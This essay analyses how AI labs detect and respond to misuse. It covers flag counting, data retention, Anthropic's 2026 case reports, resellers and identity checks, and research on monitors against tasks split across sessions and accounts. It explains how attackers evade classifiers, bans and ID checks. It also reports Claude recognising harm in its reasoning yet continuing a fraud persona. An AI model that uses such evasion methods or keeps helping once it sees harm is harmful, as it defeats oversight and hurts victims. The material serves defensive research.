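A single flag makes a customer 20 times as likely to be an abuser, but the chance is still tiny because abusers are so rare. A lab that banned accounts on a single flag would lose about 500 honest customers for every abuser it removed.

Now suppose each account sends 1,000 requests. An honest account gets one flag on average, and a malicious one gets 20. Practically all of the 100 malicious accounts get eight or more. If flags are independent of one another, an honest account has about a one in 100,000 chance of getting that many, so roughly ten honest accounts in the million do. Among the accounts with eight or more flags, the malicious share is

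100 ÷ (100 + 10) ≈ 91%

The classifier is as poor as before and still misses 98% of malicious requests. The improvement comes entirely from adding up its results.

Real flags are not independent, which can make a count of them much less accurate. Suppose one honest account in 1,000 belongs to somebody who tests software for weaknesses, and the classifier flags 2% of that person's requests too. About 1,000 honest testers then pass the threshold along with the 100 abusers, and the abusers' share of the accounts above it falls from 91% to about 9%. A lab can use such a count to decide whom to investigate, but it is a poor reason to ban anyone.

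An attacker can also divide the same 1,000 requests among 100 accounts that the lab cannot connect, so that each account sends ten. About 82 of the accounts get no flag, 17 get one, and one or two get two. The average honest account already has one flag, so none of the attacker's accounts stands out. A lab that watched new accounts for two early flags might remove one or two of them, but the attacker would still have the other 98 or 99.

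Hiding in someone else's traffic works in a similar way. A hacktivist in Anthropic's September 2026 cases blended requests into the normal traffic of companies whose API keys had leaked. In the example, a company that sends 100,000 honest requests would get about 100 flags on average. A thief who adds 1,000 requests would raise that to about 120, but around 3% of honest companies of that size would reach 120 by chance.

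This arithmetic uses only flags and account names, not the text of requests. Anthropic keeps classifier results even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), so it can already do this arithmetic for them. Flags can also be kept longer than text. An attacker who sends ten requests a day takes about 40 days to accumulate eight flags. By then a 30-day log no longer contains the earliest requests, but the lab may still have any flags on them.

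### What text adds to a count of flags

Storing content is therefore justified only if it helps detect misuse that counting flagged requests would miss. The most obvious example is a harmful project split into requests that each look harmless. If the classifier flags 0.1% of an attacker's requests, the same rate as for everybody else, the account won't stand out however many requests it sends.

Several of the September cases come close to this. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently once the developer split the work into smaller sessions. A weapons group in Yemen spread its work over many sessions so that none revealed the full purpose. A French advertising agency had Claude rewrite the same news stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. A single rewrite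 could be ordinary editing, so a reader has to see both versions to understand what the agency was doing.

Another case is weaker evidence than Anthropic suggests. A purchasing manager in Moscow used Claude to obtain restricted goods, and Anthropic writes that each request, such as a price enquiry or a search for suppliers, seemed "individually mundane". But it also reports that the manager used Claude to write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. A classifier that recognised one of those briefings could have detected the misuse without the price enquiries.

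Storing text, unlike storing only flags, also lets a lab run a newer detector over old traffic. This is most useful against short campaigns and inactive accounts. In the example, suppose a new classifier raises the detection rate for some trick from 0.1% to 2%. An attacker who is still active will collect eight new flags within about 400 requests, so the lab will soon find that account even without the old text. If the attacker finished last week, the lab can discover what happened only from the stored text.

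The remaining problem is investigation, because a count isn't enough to identify a victim who needs a warning or other accounts in the same group. If the lab keeps only flagged text, the investigator in the example can read the 20 requests that the classifier flagged but none of the 980 that it missed.

### Three operations that Anthropic stopped

The best-known case is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks and gave them to instances of Claude Code. It kept track of the campaign but showed Claude only its current task, which "appeared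 legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also claimed to work for genuine security firms. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. This supports the view that a lab has to look across requests, but it is less clear that Anthropic had to keep their text. At the attack's peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, and a lab can measure that rate without reading any of them. Anthropic does not say whether volume, flags or content triggered detection. Stored records probably mattered more over the next ten days, when Anthropic worked out how far the campaign reached, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

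In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a similarly organised operation against roughly 50 organisations. It believes the Chinese-speaking operators lived in Changsha, and it identified two as undergraduates. The group got into the systems of an education technology company and a retailer, and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in South-East Asia. A lead agent divided the work among many others. Some of these agents looked for unknown weaknesses in security products in the group's own test lab, as a legitimate researcher might, while the group separately tried to exploit the same kinds of equipment at government organisations.

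Someone who saw only the lab work could easily have taken it for research. But the attempts on government systems were presumably enough to justify a ban by themselves, if a classifier recognised them. Reading the two together mainly showed how large and well organised the group was. The operators also saved target lists, stolen logins and standing instructions in files, so that each new session could continue from the last. Whatever they loaded into a session was visible to a classifier checking that session. Agents that load a campaign's plans from files may therefore be easier to catch one request at a time than attackers who keep the plan in their heads.

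The dating-app fraud is the clearest example of misuse that can't be seen in a single exchange. A studio in China ran more than 20 apps whose users believed they were talking to real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 characters and wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. According to Anthropic, the deception and the way the studio made money from it were "not visible from inside any exchange".

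Reading all 2.36 million messages together might not have revealed the misuse either. An honest companion app would also have thousands of characters and a large volume of affectionate chat. Its customers would know they were talking to software, but that would be clear from the app's advertising, not from the chats. The studio also used Claude to build the apps, so an investigator who could connect the programming work to the chats would have had a much better chance of detecting the misuse. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character. If that happened in one exchange in 10,000, a monitor reading the reasoning would have produced more than 200 warnings in two weeks.

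Anthropic adds that most of the studio's accounts came through Chinese proxy networks, and that Anthropic's general checks for account abuse often shut down such accounts. Those checks may not need any chat text. The case is strong evidence against judging requests one at a time, but it supports linking accounts and checking what a customer sells at least as well as it supports keeping a 30-day log.

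### Harm from a single answer

For some kinds of misuse, analysing requests together comes too late. If a model gives someone dangerous biological advice, the lab cannot take it back after finding it in the logs a week later. Only a check that runs before the answer reaches the user can prevent the harm, and it works the same way whether or not the lab stores the text afterwards.

Checking requests one at a time worked in two of the biology cases in the September report, where Anthropic's live classifier provided the protection. It blocked every exchange connected with the virologists' grant application, and similar blocks kept the bird flu researcher on weak models, which Anthropic judges gave mostly clerical help. Investigators then used the surrounding material to learn who was involved and what else they were doing.

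The same report shows the limits of live screening. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The application covered the central hypothesis, experiments and doses, and proposed weakening a virus by removing a gene. The classifiers did not block it. In two other cases, involving venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through by design. Anthropic built it to keep known weapons away from novices, and these users were experts working on new compounds that might become medicines.

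More context from the same account would not necessarily have changed these decisions. The orthopoxvirus project was laid out in full in one sitting, but it was hard to judge because the same knowledge is useful for both weakening and strengthening a virus. Anthropic concludes that labs need retained data as well as information about the account and the institution, but its cases give less support for the retained data. Retained text is still of some use in the toxin case, where the researcher asked Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports. That looks worse to someone who has read the research than to someone who sees only the request.

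### Experiments on tasks split into parts

Published cases leave out whatever the monitors missed, so researchers have staged divided tasks themselves to measure how many a monitor catches.

Monitors are good at detecting a harmful task split into steps when all the steps are in one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tests 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, some of which contain a harmful task split into three to thirteen harmless-looking steps. On these split tasks, the monitors that judge the agent's actions reach an AUC of 0.95, meaning that, given one harmful and one benign conversation, they score the harmful one as more suspicious 95% of the time. A classifier could do this under zero data retention (ZDR), since each request includes the conversation so far.

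The monitors were much worse at flagging attacks at the right time. The benchmark gives credit only if the first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. In one transcript, that window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a flag at message 1 is too early and a flag at message 71 is too late. An early flag interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong yet, while a late one comes after the data has been taken. Every monitor did poorly on this measure when tasks were divided.

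Models are more likely to help with a harmful project when its steps are split across separate conversations. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the steps of two such projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device. On average, the attack succeeded in 18.7% of runs when a single prompt contained all the steps, 26% when the steps came one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each step went to a new session. Splitting the work made no meaningful difference for two of the models.

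Their proposed monitor, Magnet, follows the user across sessions:

1. Experts list the components that each type of attack needs.
2. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks every component on the list as present or absent.
3. Magnet adds the new marks to the user's running inventory. A component stays there once the user has it, and repeats add nothing.
4. It flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack.

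Each session j gives a row of zeros and ones, v<sub>j</sub>, and the inventory is V = v<sub>1</sub> OR v<sub>2</sub> OR v<sub>3</sub>, and so on. Harmless sessions can't dilute the evidence, because adding a zero never changes a one. This is an advantage over monitors that keep only the most suspicious messages, since an attacker can flood those with duplicates. When Isak and Dressman repeated part of an attack 25 times, recall (the share of attacks caught) fell from 59% to 43% for a monitor of that kind and from 73% to 66% for Magnet.

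Magnet matters to the retention dispute because it offers an option between keeping a bare flag and keeping the full text. The lab could keep the list that the model has marked for each conversation and delete the conversation itself. The list is arguably just another classifier result, although it would tell the lab more about a customer than a score does. It also has the same weakness as stored flags, because if experts later think of a new attack, the lab can't check for it in conversations it has already deleted.

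Magnet also assumes that each person uses one account. So does an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), whose defences use a user's past queries and responses. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They built an attack in which a weaker model directs stronger ones, each working in a separate account and seeing only its own part of the task. The weaker model solved none of a set of hard hacking exercises alone, but solved 37–40% with the stronger models' help. A monitor that checked one account's context at a time almost always caught attacks divided within a single conversation, but at modest false positive rates it caught only about 20% of the attacks split across accounts.

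The defence first gives each request an ordinary suspicion score. It then groups the request with similar ones from any account, much as Clio groups conversations, but does this as traffic arrives. If a group collects enough suspicious material, a second model reads the worst examples together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. Most requests never reach this stage, so about 99% of traffic is barely delayed. The second model needs stored text to read, but only from the suspicious part of the traffic.

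The table compares these monitors. The false positive rates for Isak and Dressman are calculated from their published results, which are consistent with a test set of 168 attackers and 168 innocent users.

| Test | Monitor | Attacks caught | Innocent use flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isak and Dressman | Each session separately | 44.6% | About 1.8% of users |
| Isak and Dressman | Most suspicious messages across sessions | 72.0% | About 4.2% of users |
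| Isak and Dressman | Magnet | 75.0% | About 3.6% of users |
| Brown and colleagues, 10 benign conversations per harmful one | Each context separately | 75.0% | 2.72% of conversations |
| Brown and colleagues, 10 benign conversations per harmful one | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% of conversations |
| Brown and colleagues, 100 benign conversations per harmful one | Each context separately | 55% | 1.47% of conversations |
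| Brown and colleagues, 100 benign conversations per harmful one | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% of conversations |

In every test, looking across requests catches more misuse than judging each request alone. But in Brown and colleagues' simulated traffic, a monitor that judges each request alone still catches more than half of the campaigns, because a campaign counts as caught once the monitor refuses any one of its requests. Looking across requests adds roughly ten percentage points. It also stops attacks sooner, which may matter more than the extra catches if an attack does most of its damage in the final steps.

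The false positive rates are far too high for automatic bans. Magnet flags an attacker about 21 times as often as it flags an innocent user, almost the same ratio as for the single flag in the invented example. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, a user flagged by Magnet has about a 0.2% chance of being malicious. Refusing 1.47% of benign conversations would mean 14,700 refusals per million benign conversations. These monitors can be used to select what to examine next, but a person or another system then has to examine it, which is again easier with the text.

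### Accounts that nothing connects

Brown and colleagues' method depends on an attacker's accounts having something in common, which they often do. Six testers attacked the monitor for two months and tended to reuse variants of the same trick under different accounts, so the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to catch. But the testers could delay detection by describing related pieces of work in different words, and Brown and colleagues say that a determined attacker can still hide.

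*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows why reading each request more carefully does not remove this limit. Suppose three accounts each request a different harmless piece of code. The accounts could all belong to one attacker who will combine the answers, or to three unconnected people. If every word, account name and timestamp is the same in both cases, a monitor that sees only these must treat both cases alike, so it either lets the attacker through or blocks the three unconnected people as well.

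They tested this with 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly, and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of functionality. A monitor was allowed to block at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten policies, including one that knew exactly what each request would provide, either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On task types the monitors had not seen before, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt, and every time after one retry. A version of Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor stayed within the limits only by blocking nothing.

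The test is deliberately hard. Its tasks are synthetic, and Sun and colleagues gave every piece of an attack at least ten honest counterparts, which removes the slips that real attackers make. The French agency in the September report, for example, hosted about 70 supposedly independent news sites on shared infrastructure. Stored text gives investigators plenty to connect when a group is that careless, but a month of text adds little to a month of flags when a careful group uses accounts that share nothing.

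Sun and colleagues conclude that defenders need evidence from outside the requests, such as a reliable way to link identities or a cost for creating new ones. In the invented example, a payment card shared by the 100 small accounts would link the attacker's 20 flags without anyone having to read the requests.

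## Do payment and identity checks keep abusers out?

Payment and identity checks are the obvious source of this outside evidence. The public record only partly supports the common assumption that customers who pay and identify themselves are safer than those who do neither. In 2026, basic checks failed to stop companies that wanted thousands of Claude accounts, and even a thorough check of a customer doesn't stop a thief from using that customer's API key.

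### The campaigns to copy Claude

Labs routinely use distillation, or training one model on another's answers, to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic forbids outsiders to distill Claude and does not sell Claude in China. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributes unauthorised distillation to seven Chinese labs. Many of the requests were ordinary programming or reasoning tasks, so these campaigns are weak evidence about how well classifiers catch malware. But they are a good test of account checks, because the operators needed many accounts for months while Anthropic was trying to remove them.

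The largest campaign came from operators whom Anthropic links to Alibaba. They made over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, mainly to collect its reasoning, and used the results to help train Alibaba's Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign ran at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts:

3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 860 exchanges per account per day

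That is one request every 100 seconds, day and night. Nobody sends that many by chatting, but a programmer's coding agent could in a working day, because it sends a new request after almost every step. A daily limit low enough to catch these accounts would also catch some legitimate customers.

An earlier count gives a much lighter load per account. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts from 22 April to 5 June. The table compares this with the other campaigns. Its last column is calculated as if every account was active throughout. Accounts that Anthropic banned early must have carried a heavier load while they were active.

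| Campaign | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | One day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 860 |
| Alibaba, June count | 22 April–5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Zhipu, reasoning clean-up only | Ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 13 |
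| Moonshot | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |

Moonshot's accounts averaged about six requests a day, which is light use even for a free account. Many of the requests came from real people with ordinary tasks. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as the work of its Kimi model, and saving some of the exchanges for training.

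Bans did little to slow these operators. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the pools may have belonged to commercial resellers with several clients. If both of Anthropic's counts for Alibaba are complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day until the end of July. But Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter, in which case fewer of the exchanges came after 5 June. Either way, the campaign continued into July, after Anthropic had identified it.

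Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, had already attributed over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. The campaigns with totals in the September report add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times as many, though some of the increase may reflect better detection.

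Anthropic made all of these attributions, and it competes with the companies it names. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* notes that Google and OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of coordinated copying in February.

Payment requirements did not keep the operators out. Alibaba's first pool used virtual cards and disposable email addresses, and other networks used stolen cards. Having to pay legitimately would probably not have deterred them either. At a hypothetical one cent per exchange, 151 million exchanges would cost about $1.5 million, which a company of Alibaba's size can afford.

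Anthropic found that the accounts most often exploited in the February cases were for education, security research and start-ups. Customers who claim to belong to these groups can get better terms or more trust, which gives people a reason to lie. Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three.

Anthropic was already asking selected users for government ID when Alibaba's campaign began, but it has not published how many of the fraudulent accounts it asked. The campaign is therefore good evidence against relying on email, phone and card checks, but only weak evidence against relying on government ID checks.

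### Stolen keys

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to leak it, stole AI keys when they broke into enterprise software vendors. According to Anthropic, they used one of them for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued attacking a non-profit they had already breached. One affiliate also used the key to work on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

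According to Anthropic, a stolen AI key can be resold, lets the thief run attacks at someone else's expense, and makes the activity look like the owner's. Some criminals now seek out AI keys for these reasons. A Russian-speaking group that used to attack hotel-booking platforms tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into giving up keys for several labs' models, then switched to those keys for its own attacks. The group tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. In all these cases, the keys came from customers' systems, and Anthropic's own systems were not breached.

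Microsoft's lawsuit over its Azure OpenAI Service shows that abusers can also take over the accounts of customers a provider has approved. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network that broke into customers' accounts with exposed credentials, altered what the AI services would do, and resold the access, often at several service levels and prices. Buyers also got instructions for making sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and in February 2025 named four, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

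Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) gives more detail, though its claims are allegations, not court findings. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' keys to make prohibited images. It found that the keys had been stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft limited the service to customers who met its eligibility criteria, so the thieves were using accounts it had reason to trust. They produced thousands of harmful images. But three of the seven alleged users did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules, so some buyers may simply have wanted access.

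The complaint does not say whether any of the stolen keys belonged to a customer with abuse monitoring switched off. If one did, Microsoft's reviewers would have had no stored text or images to examine.

A stolen key is worth roughly the work it can do in a day multiplied by the number of days before somebody revokes it. A trusted tier can increase both. Large customers usually have high usage limits and pay afterwards, so a thief can run a lot of work before anyone sees the bill. Requests made with a vetted security firm's key may also be refused less often.

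The theft can last longer because the thief's activity looks less strange. A lab expects a security firm to send exploit code and a bank's traffic to vary by thousands of requests from day to day. If the customer has zero data retention, investigators cannot compare last week's text with this week's. The lab also has good reason to hesitate before cutting off a hospital on ambiguous evidence, but it loses little by closing a new account with a throwaway email address.

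Some newer rules for vetted customers address key theft. Anthropic requires its Defense Access customers to replace keys every seven days, which would have cut the three-week theft to about one week unless the thief could still get into the customer's systems and take the new key. Anthropic describes one scheme in which malicious software on victims' computers kept sending criminals new credentials as the old ones stopped working. OpenAI requires GPT-6 Cyber customers to register their network addresses, which is probably a stronger protection because a copied key should then fail on the thief's own computer.

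Knowing the customer does help once the lab suspects a theft. The lab can call the bank's security team, which also wants the thief removed, whereas someone behind a fake account would not cooperate.

### Why proxy resellers exist

Many of the fraudulent and stolen accounts end up with proxy resellers, which pass other people's requests to a model through accounts they control, often without the lab's permission. Legitimate gateways also pass requests on, but openly and under agreements with the labs. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the unofficial market, whose services Chinese developers call transfer stations. This market exists mainly because many people in China want to use Claude and Anthropic won't sell it to them. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to sell to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms based in China.

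Resellers also compete on price. Qian found that they usually charge one yuan for usage that officially costs a dollar, and reports discounts of 70–90%. Part of the discount comes from the labs' own pricing, because a flat subscription can cost much less than the same usage through the metered API. A reseller can buy a subscription and split it among customers. Suppose a hypothetical $200 subscription allows usage that would cost $2,000 on the API. If ten people share it equally and pay $40 each, each pays 80% less than the API price and the reseller makes $200. The lab's records would list one paying subscriber for an account used by ten people.

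Resellers obtain other discounts by methods closer to theft. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, reports that they pool API keys, abuse free trials, route requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots and sometimes use stolen cards. Qian thinks it is hard to tell how much of the supply comes from fraudulent cards and how much from bending the labs' terms.

Most of the customers are probably not attackers. Qian mentions professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial services in the code behind 187 academic papers, most of them by authors in places such as China where access is restricted. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. These ordinary customers make the problem worse for a lab, because their money pays for a supply of accounts that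 the fake dating apps and the virologists' platform in Anthropic's September report could also use.

### What passes through a reseller

When a request comes through a reseller, the lab sees the reseller's account and network address. One account may carry requests from dozens of people, and one person's requests may be spread across thousands of accounts, so counting flags per account is almost useless. Banning an account does not help much either, because the reseller sends the next request through another one and the attacker may not notice. Qian writes that suppliers can set up a replacement proxy within hours.

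The lab still receives the text, which can help identify the user. One of Moonshot's customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The customer believed the data was going to Kimi. Anthropic had no account in the customer's name, but it could infer a likely employer from the content. This supports keeping text, but it also shows how a person's data can reach a company they never chose to deal with.

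The reseller can also record everything, including the prompts, the answers and any code that a programming agent reads. Some Chinese developers told Qian that cheap access merely attracts customers and that the real profit comes from the logs. In May, she considered it unverified that resellers were systematically collecting and selling them. Anthropic provided some evidence in September, when it reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had trained on conversations bought from outside data sellers, which had logged them through applications and routing services. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a reseller offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and inferred that the purpose was to collect training data.

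Someone who uses a reseller to avoid showing Anthropic a passport may end up with less privacy, because the lab and the reseller can both keep the conversation and neither has to give this user the terms in the lab's normal customer contract. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access, sent the requests to a different model, and installed software that stole its customers' Anthropic logins for sale to other resellers.

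Selling a different model under Claude's name may be fairly common. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 endpoints on six resale platforms by asking obscure factual questions. The genuine model answers these questions the same way each time, even if wrongly, while other models tend to answer differently. An endpoint failed if the genuine model would have less than a 5% chance of giving that many different answers.

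Seven of the 28 failed, and six of those seven were sold as Claude. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, but others were far from it. The real Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with its own earlier answers 1.3% of the time, while one platform's version disagreed with those same answers 43.8% of the time. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a lower and a higher price. The cheaper version failed on five of them, and the more expensive version failed on only one. A failure shows that the answers don't match but not why, though an obvious possibility is that the platform used a cheaper model.

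Zhang and colleagues found a higher failure rate, with 11 of 24 endpoints from three services failing a different test. That test gave false alarms 3% of the time in their own trials, but wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine models when Fang and colleagues tried it. The lower failure rate is therefore probably more reliable.

These substitutions affect misuse detection because the request may never reach the lab named in the advertisement. If a scammer buys "Claude" and gets another company's model, the scammer's requests don't pass through Anthropic's classifiers or appear in its logs.

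### What the checks still achieve

The case for payment and identity checks does not require them to stop everyone. They make abuse more expensive, and the extra cost depends on how quickly the lab finds bad accounts. Qian cites a black market in which iris scans for Worldcoin, a digital identity project, sold for under $30 each. Suppose a verified Claude identity cost $30, and an operator needed 5,000 accounts and had to replace them every ten days. Over three months, that would take about nine sets:

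5,000 × 9 × $30 = $1.35 million

This cost is less than a cent per exchange over 151 million exchanges, so a large company could pay it. The company would also need 45,000 people whose documents the lab had not seen before, which may be harder to get. If the lab found each set in one day, the company would need ten times the people and money. A lone scammer faces a similar choice on a smaller scale and may well give up after the second or third ban.

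Evading identity checks can also harm people who have nothing to do with AI. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person, and warns that criminals can later use their faces to open fraudulent bank accounts.

Payment also leaves evidence even when it fails to keep an abuser out. In the February cases, Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. It traced other accounts through network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Links like these let the lab remove a whole group of accounts together. They also work on accounts whose requests look harmless, where the clustering monitors in the last section failed.

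A lab can save its strictest check for accounts that look suspicious. Anthropic's systems can ask for ID when they detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and the company bans accounts that don't comply. This affects far fewer honest people than asking everyone at sign-up, and it forces a reseller to find a matching person for an account already in use. Soon after the checks began, Osawa reported in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that they might end access for Chinese businesses that had been getting around the restrictions. The effect was at best partial, since Qian could still use Claude from mainland China in May without facing an ID check.

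If an abuser used a stolen API key, the request for ID would go to the key's honest owner, who would pass the check. The request could still help by alerting the owner that something was wrong.

### Whether misuse falls or moves

Zhipu's switch from Claude Fable to models it judged less guarded is the clearest example of an abuser responding to stronger controls. According to Anthropic, Zhipu wanted examples of a leading American model solving hacking puzzles before it released its GLM 5.3 model. After giving up on Fable, it used another American lab's best model to produce the solutions and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade them.

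A count of blocked requests at Anthropic would have looked like a success, but it would not have included the attack on the other lab. Labs can find out about such moves only by exchanging information, and Anthropic says it shares technical details of these campaigns with other labs and cloud companies.

Abusers do not always move towards weaker controls. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours because it wanted the best answers available. Guarding the strongest model well hinders an abuser like this even if older models remain open, which is a reason to put the strictest checks there.

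Misuse is hardest to measure when it moves to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. There is no account to ban or provider's log to search, so this misuse disappears from the labs' threat reports. A fall in reported cases could mean that abusers gave up or that they switched to these models. Some people have switched without knowing it. Zhang and colleagues found that several endpoints sold as OpenAI models answered more like open models from Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek.

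The copying campaigns could make this alternative more attractive. In February, Anthropic argued that models trained on Claude's answers are unlikely to inherit its safeguards, and that releasing them openly would spread dangerous abilities beyond anyone's control. In September, it reported that in its own research, distilled models could help with biological or cyber tasks even when the copied conversations contained little about either. Anthropic gives no figures, and it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of being copied. The argument is still plausible. If it is right, a lab that fails to stop fake accounts could later help people who never open an account anywhere.

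Strict checks make the most sense for abilities that open models lack, because an abuser who leaves to avoid the checks has to use a less capable model. They make less sense for tasks that a free model already does well, such as writing fake comments. Someone who does that work through a lightly checked account at least leaves text and payment records that an investigator can follow, and requiring a passport might only drive them elsewhere.

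## What a provider can do after a flag

Detecting possible misuse helps only if someone acts on it. After a flag, someone has to check whether the flag is correct, stop the abuser and warn any victims. The access tier determines which company can do this, and sometimes the company that learns of the misuse cannot see who the victim is.

### One phishing attack in four tiers

Suppose someone uses a model to build a fake login page for a chain of clinics, and later to sort the passwords that staff typed into it. A safety classifier flags the sorting. The table shows what would probably happen next in each of four access tiers, under the terms in effect in late 2026.

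| Tier | Who learns of it | What evidence survives | Who can stop it | Who can warn the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chat account | The lab | The chats, unless the user deleted them more than about a month ago | The lab | The lab |
| Metered API key | The lab, and the developer if the lab tells it | At OpenAI, up to 30 days of text by default | The lab, or the developer if one of its users is responsible | The lab or the developer |
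| Enterprise customer with zero data retention (ZDR) | The lab, and the customer if the lab tells it | The classifier's result, flagged text at Anthropic, and anything the customer logged | The lab or the customer | Often only the customer |
| Model bought through a cloud company | The cloud company | Whatever that company logs, such as 30 days of text for Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | The cloud company | The cloud company |

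When a free account is flagged, the lab can handle the whole response itself. The chats probably name the targeted clinics, and banning the account affects nobody else. But the attacker can open another account the same day.

When an API key is flagged, the lab first has to work out who the attacker is. The attacker may own the key, have stolen it, or be one user of an honest company's app. Telling the key's owner is right if the key was stolen, but if the owner is the attacker, the warning gives them time to move to another account.

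Under ZDR, OpenAI's staff would know that the classifier had detected cyber misuse, but not which clinics were under attack. Anthropic may keep the flagged exchange, but if the attacker built the page in a separate conversation, that exchange could contain passwords without the clinics' names. The customer would then have to search its own records, which may contain little. Anthropic normally gives organisations access to transcripts of Claude Code sessions on their employees' computers and stores them for six years by default, but it does not capture these sessions under ZDR.

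If an attacker buys access to a model through a cloud company, the lab that made the model may never hear about the attack. The cloud company might be able to do more than the lab could, for instance if it also hosts a fake login page used in the attack.

### Choosing a response

An attack can be over before anyone has read the alert. In one of its September 2026 cases, Anthropic describes criminals who went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. A warning with a seven-day deadline, which OpenAI gives some API customers, would not stop an attack this fast. The quickest responses therefore have to be automatic. They will sometimes be wrong, so they should be easy to reverse.

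Blocking a reply is the mildest response and works in every tier, but the attacker can rephrase the request and try again. A provider can also remove access to only the most dangerous feature. When Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it built in an option to disable the tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. A customer flagged by mistake could still use the model for everything else.

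Requiring identification slows down someone with a fake account but does little to stop someone using a stolen API key. Suspending the key stops the thief at once but also interrupts the owner's work, so the provider needs a contact at the customer who will answer at night and can issue a new key.

After a serious violation, the provider may also ban linked accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes disabling a user's other accounts and trying to stop that person from opening new ones. But accounts that appear linked can belong to different people. Two students may share a network address, and a parent's card may pay for several people's subscriptions.

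Labs can warn each other about abusers by sharing indicators such as network addresses, domain names and payment details. They can do this even under zero data retention (ZDR), because many indicators don't come from prompts. Anthropic is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that in 2026 announced plans to share such information with organisations beyond its members. Wider sharing would make it harder for an abuser to switch providers, but it would also spread mistakes, so a security firm wrongly flagged by one lab could come under suspicion at others.

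### The cost of a wrong suspension

A simple calculation shows why the same evidence can justify suspending one customer and not another. Let p be the chance that a flagged account is abusive, H the harm an abuser would do in a day, and C the cost of cutting off an honest customer for a day. Suspending the account is better than waiting if

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H)

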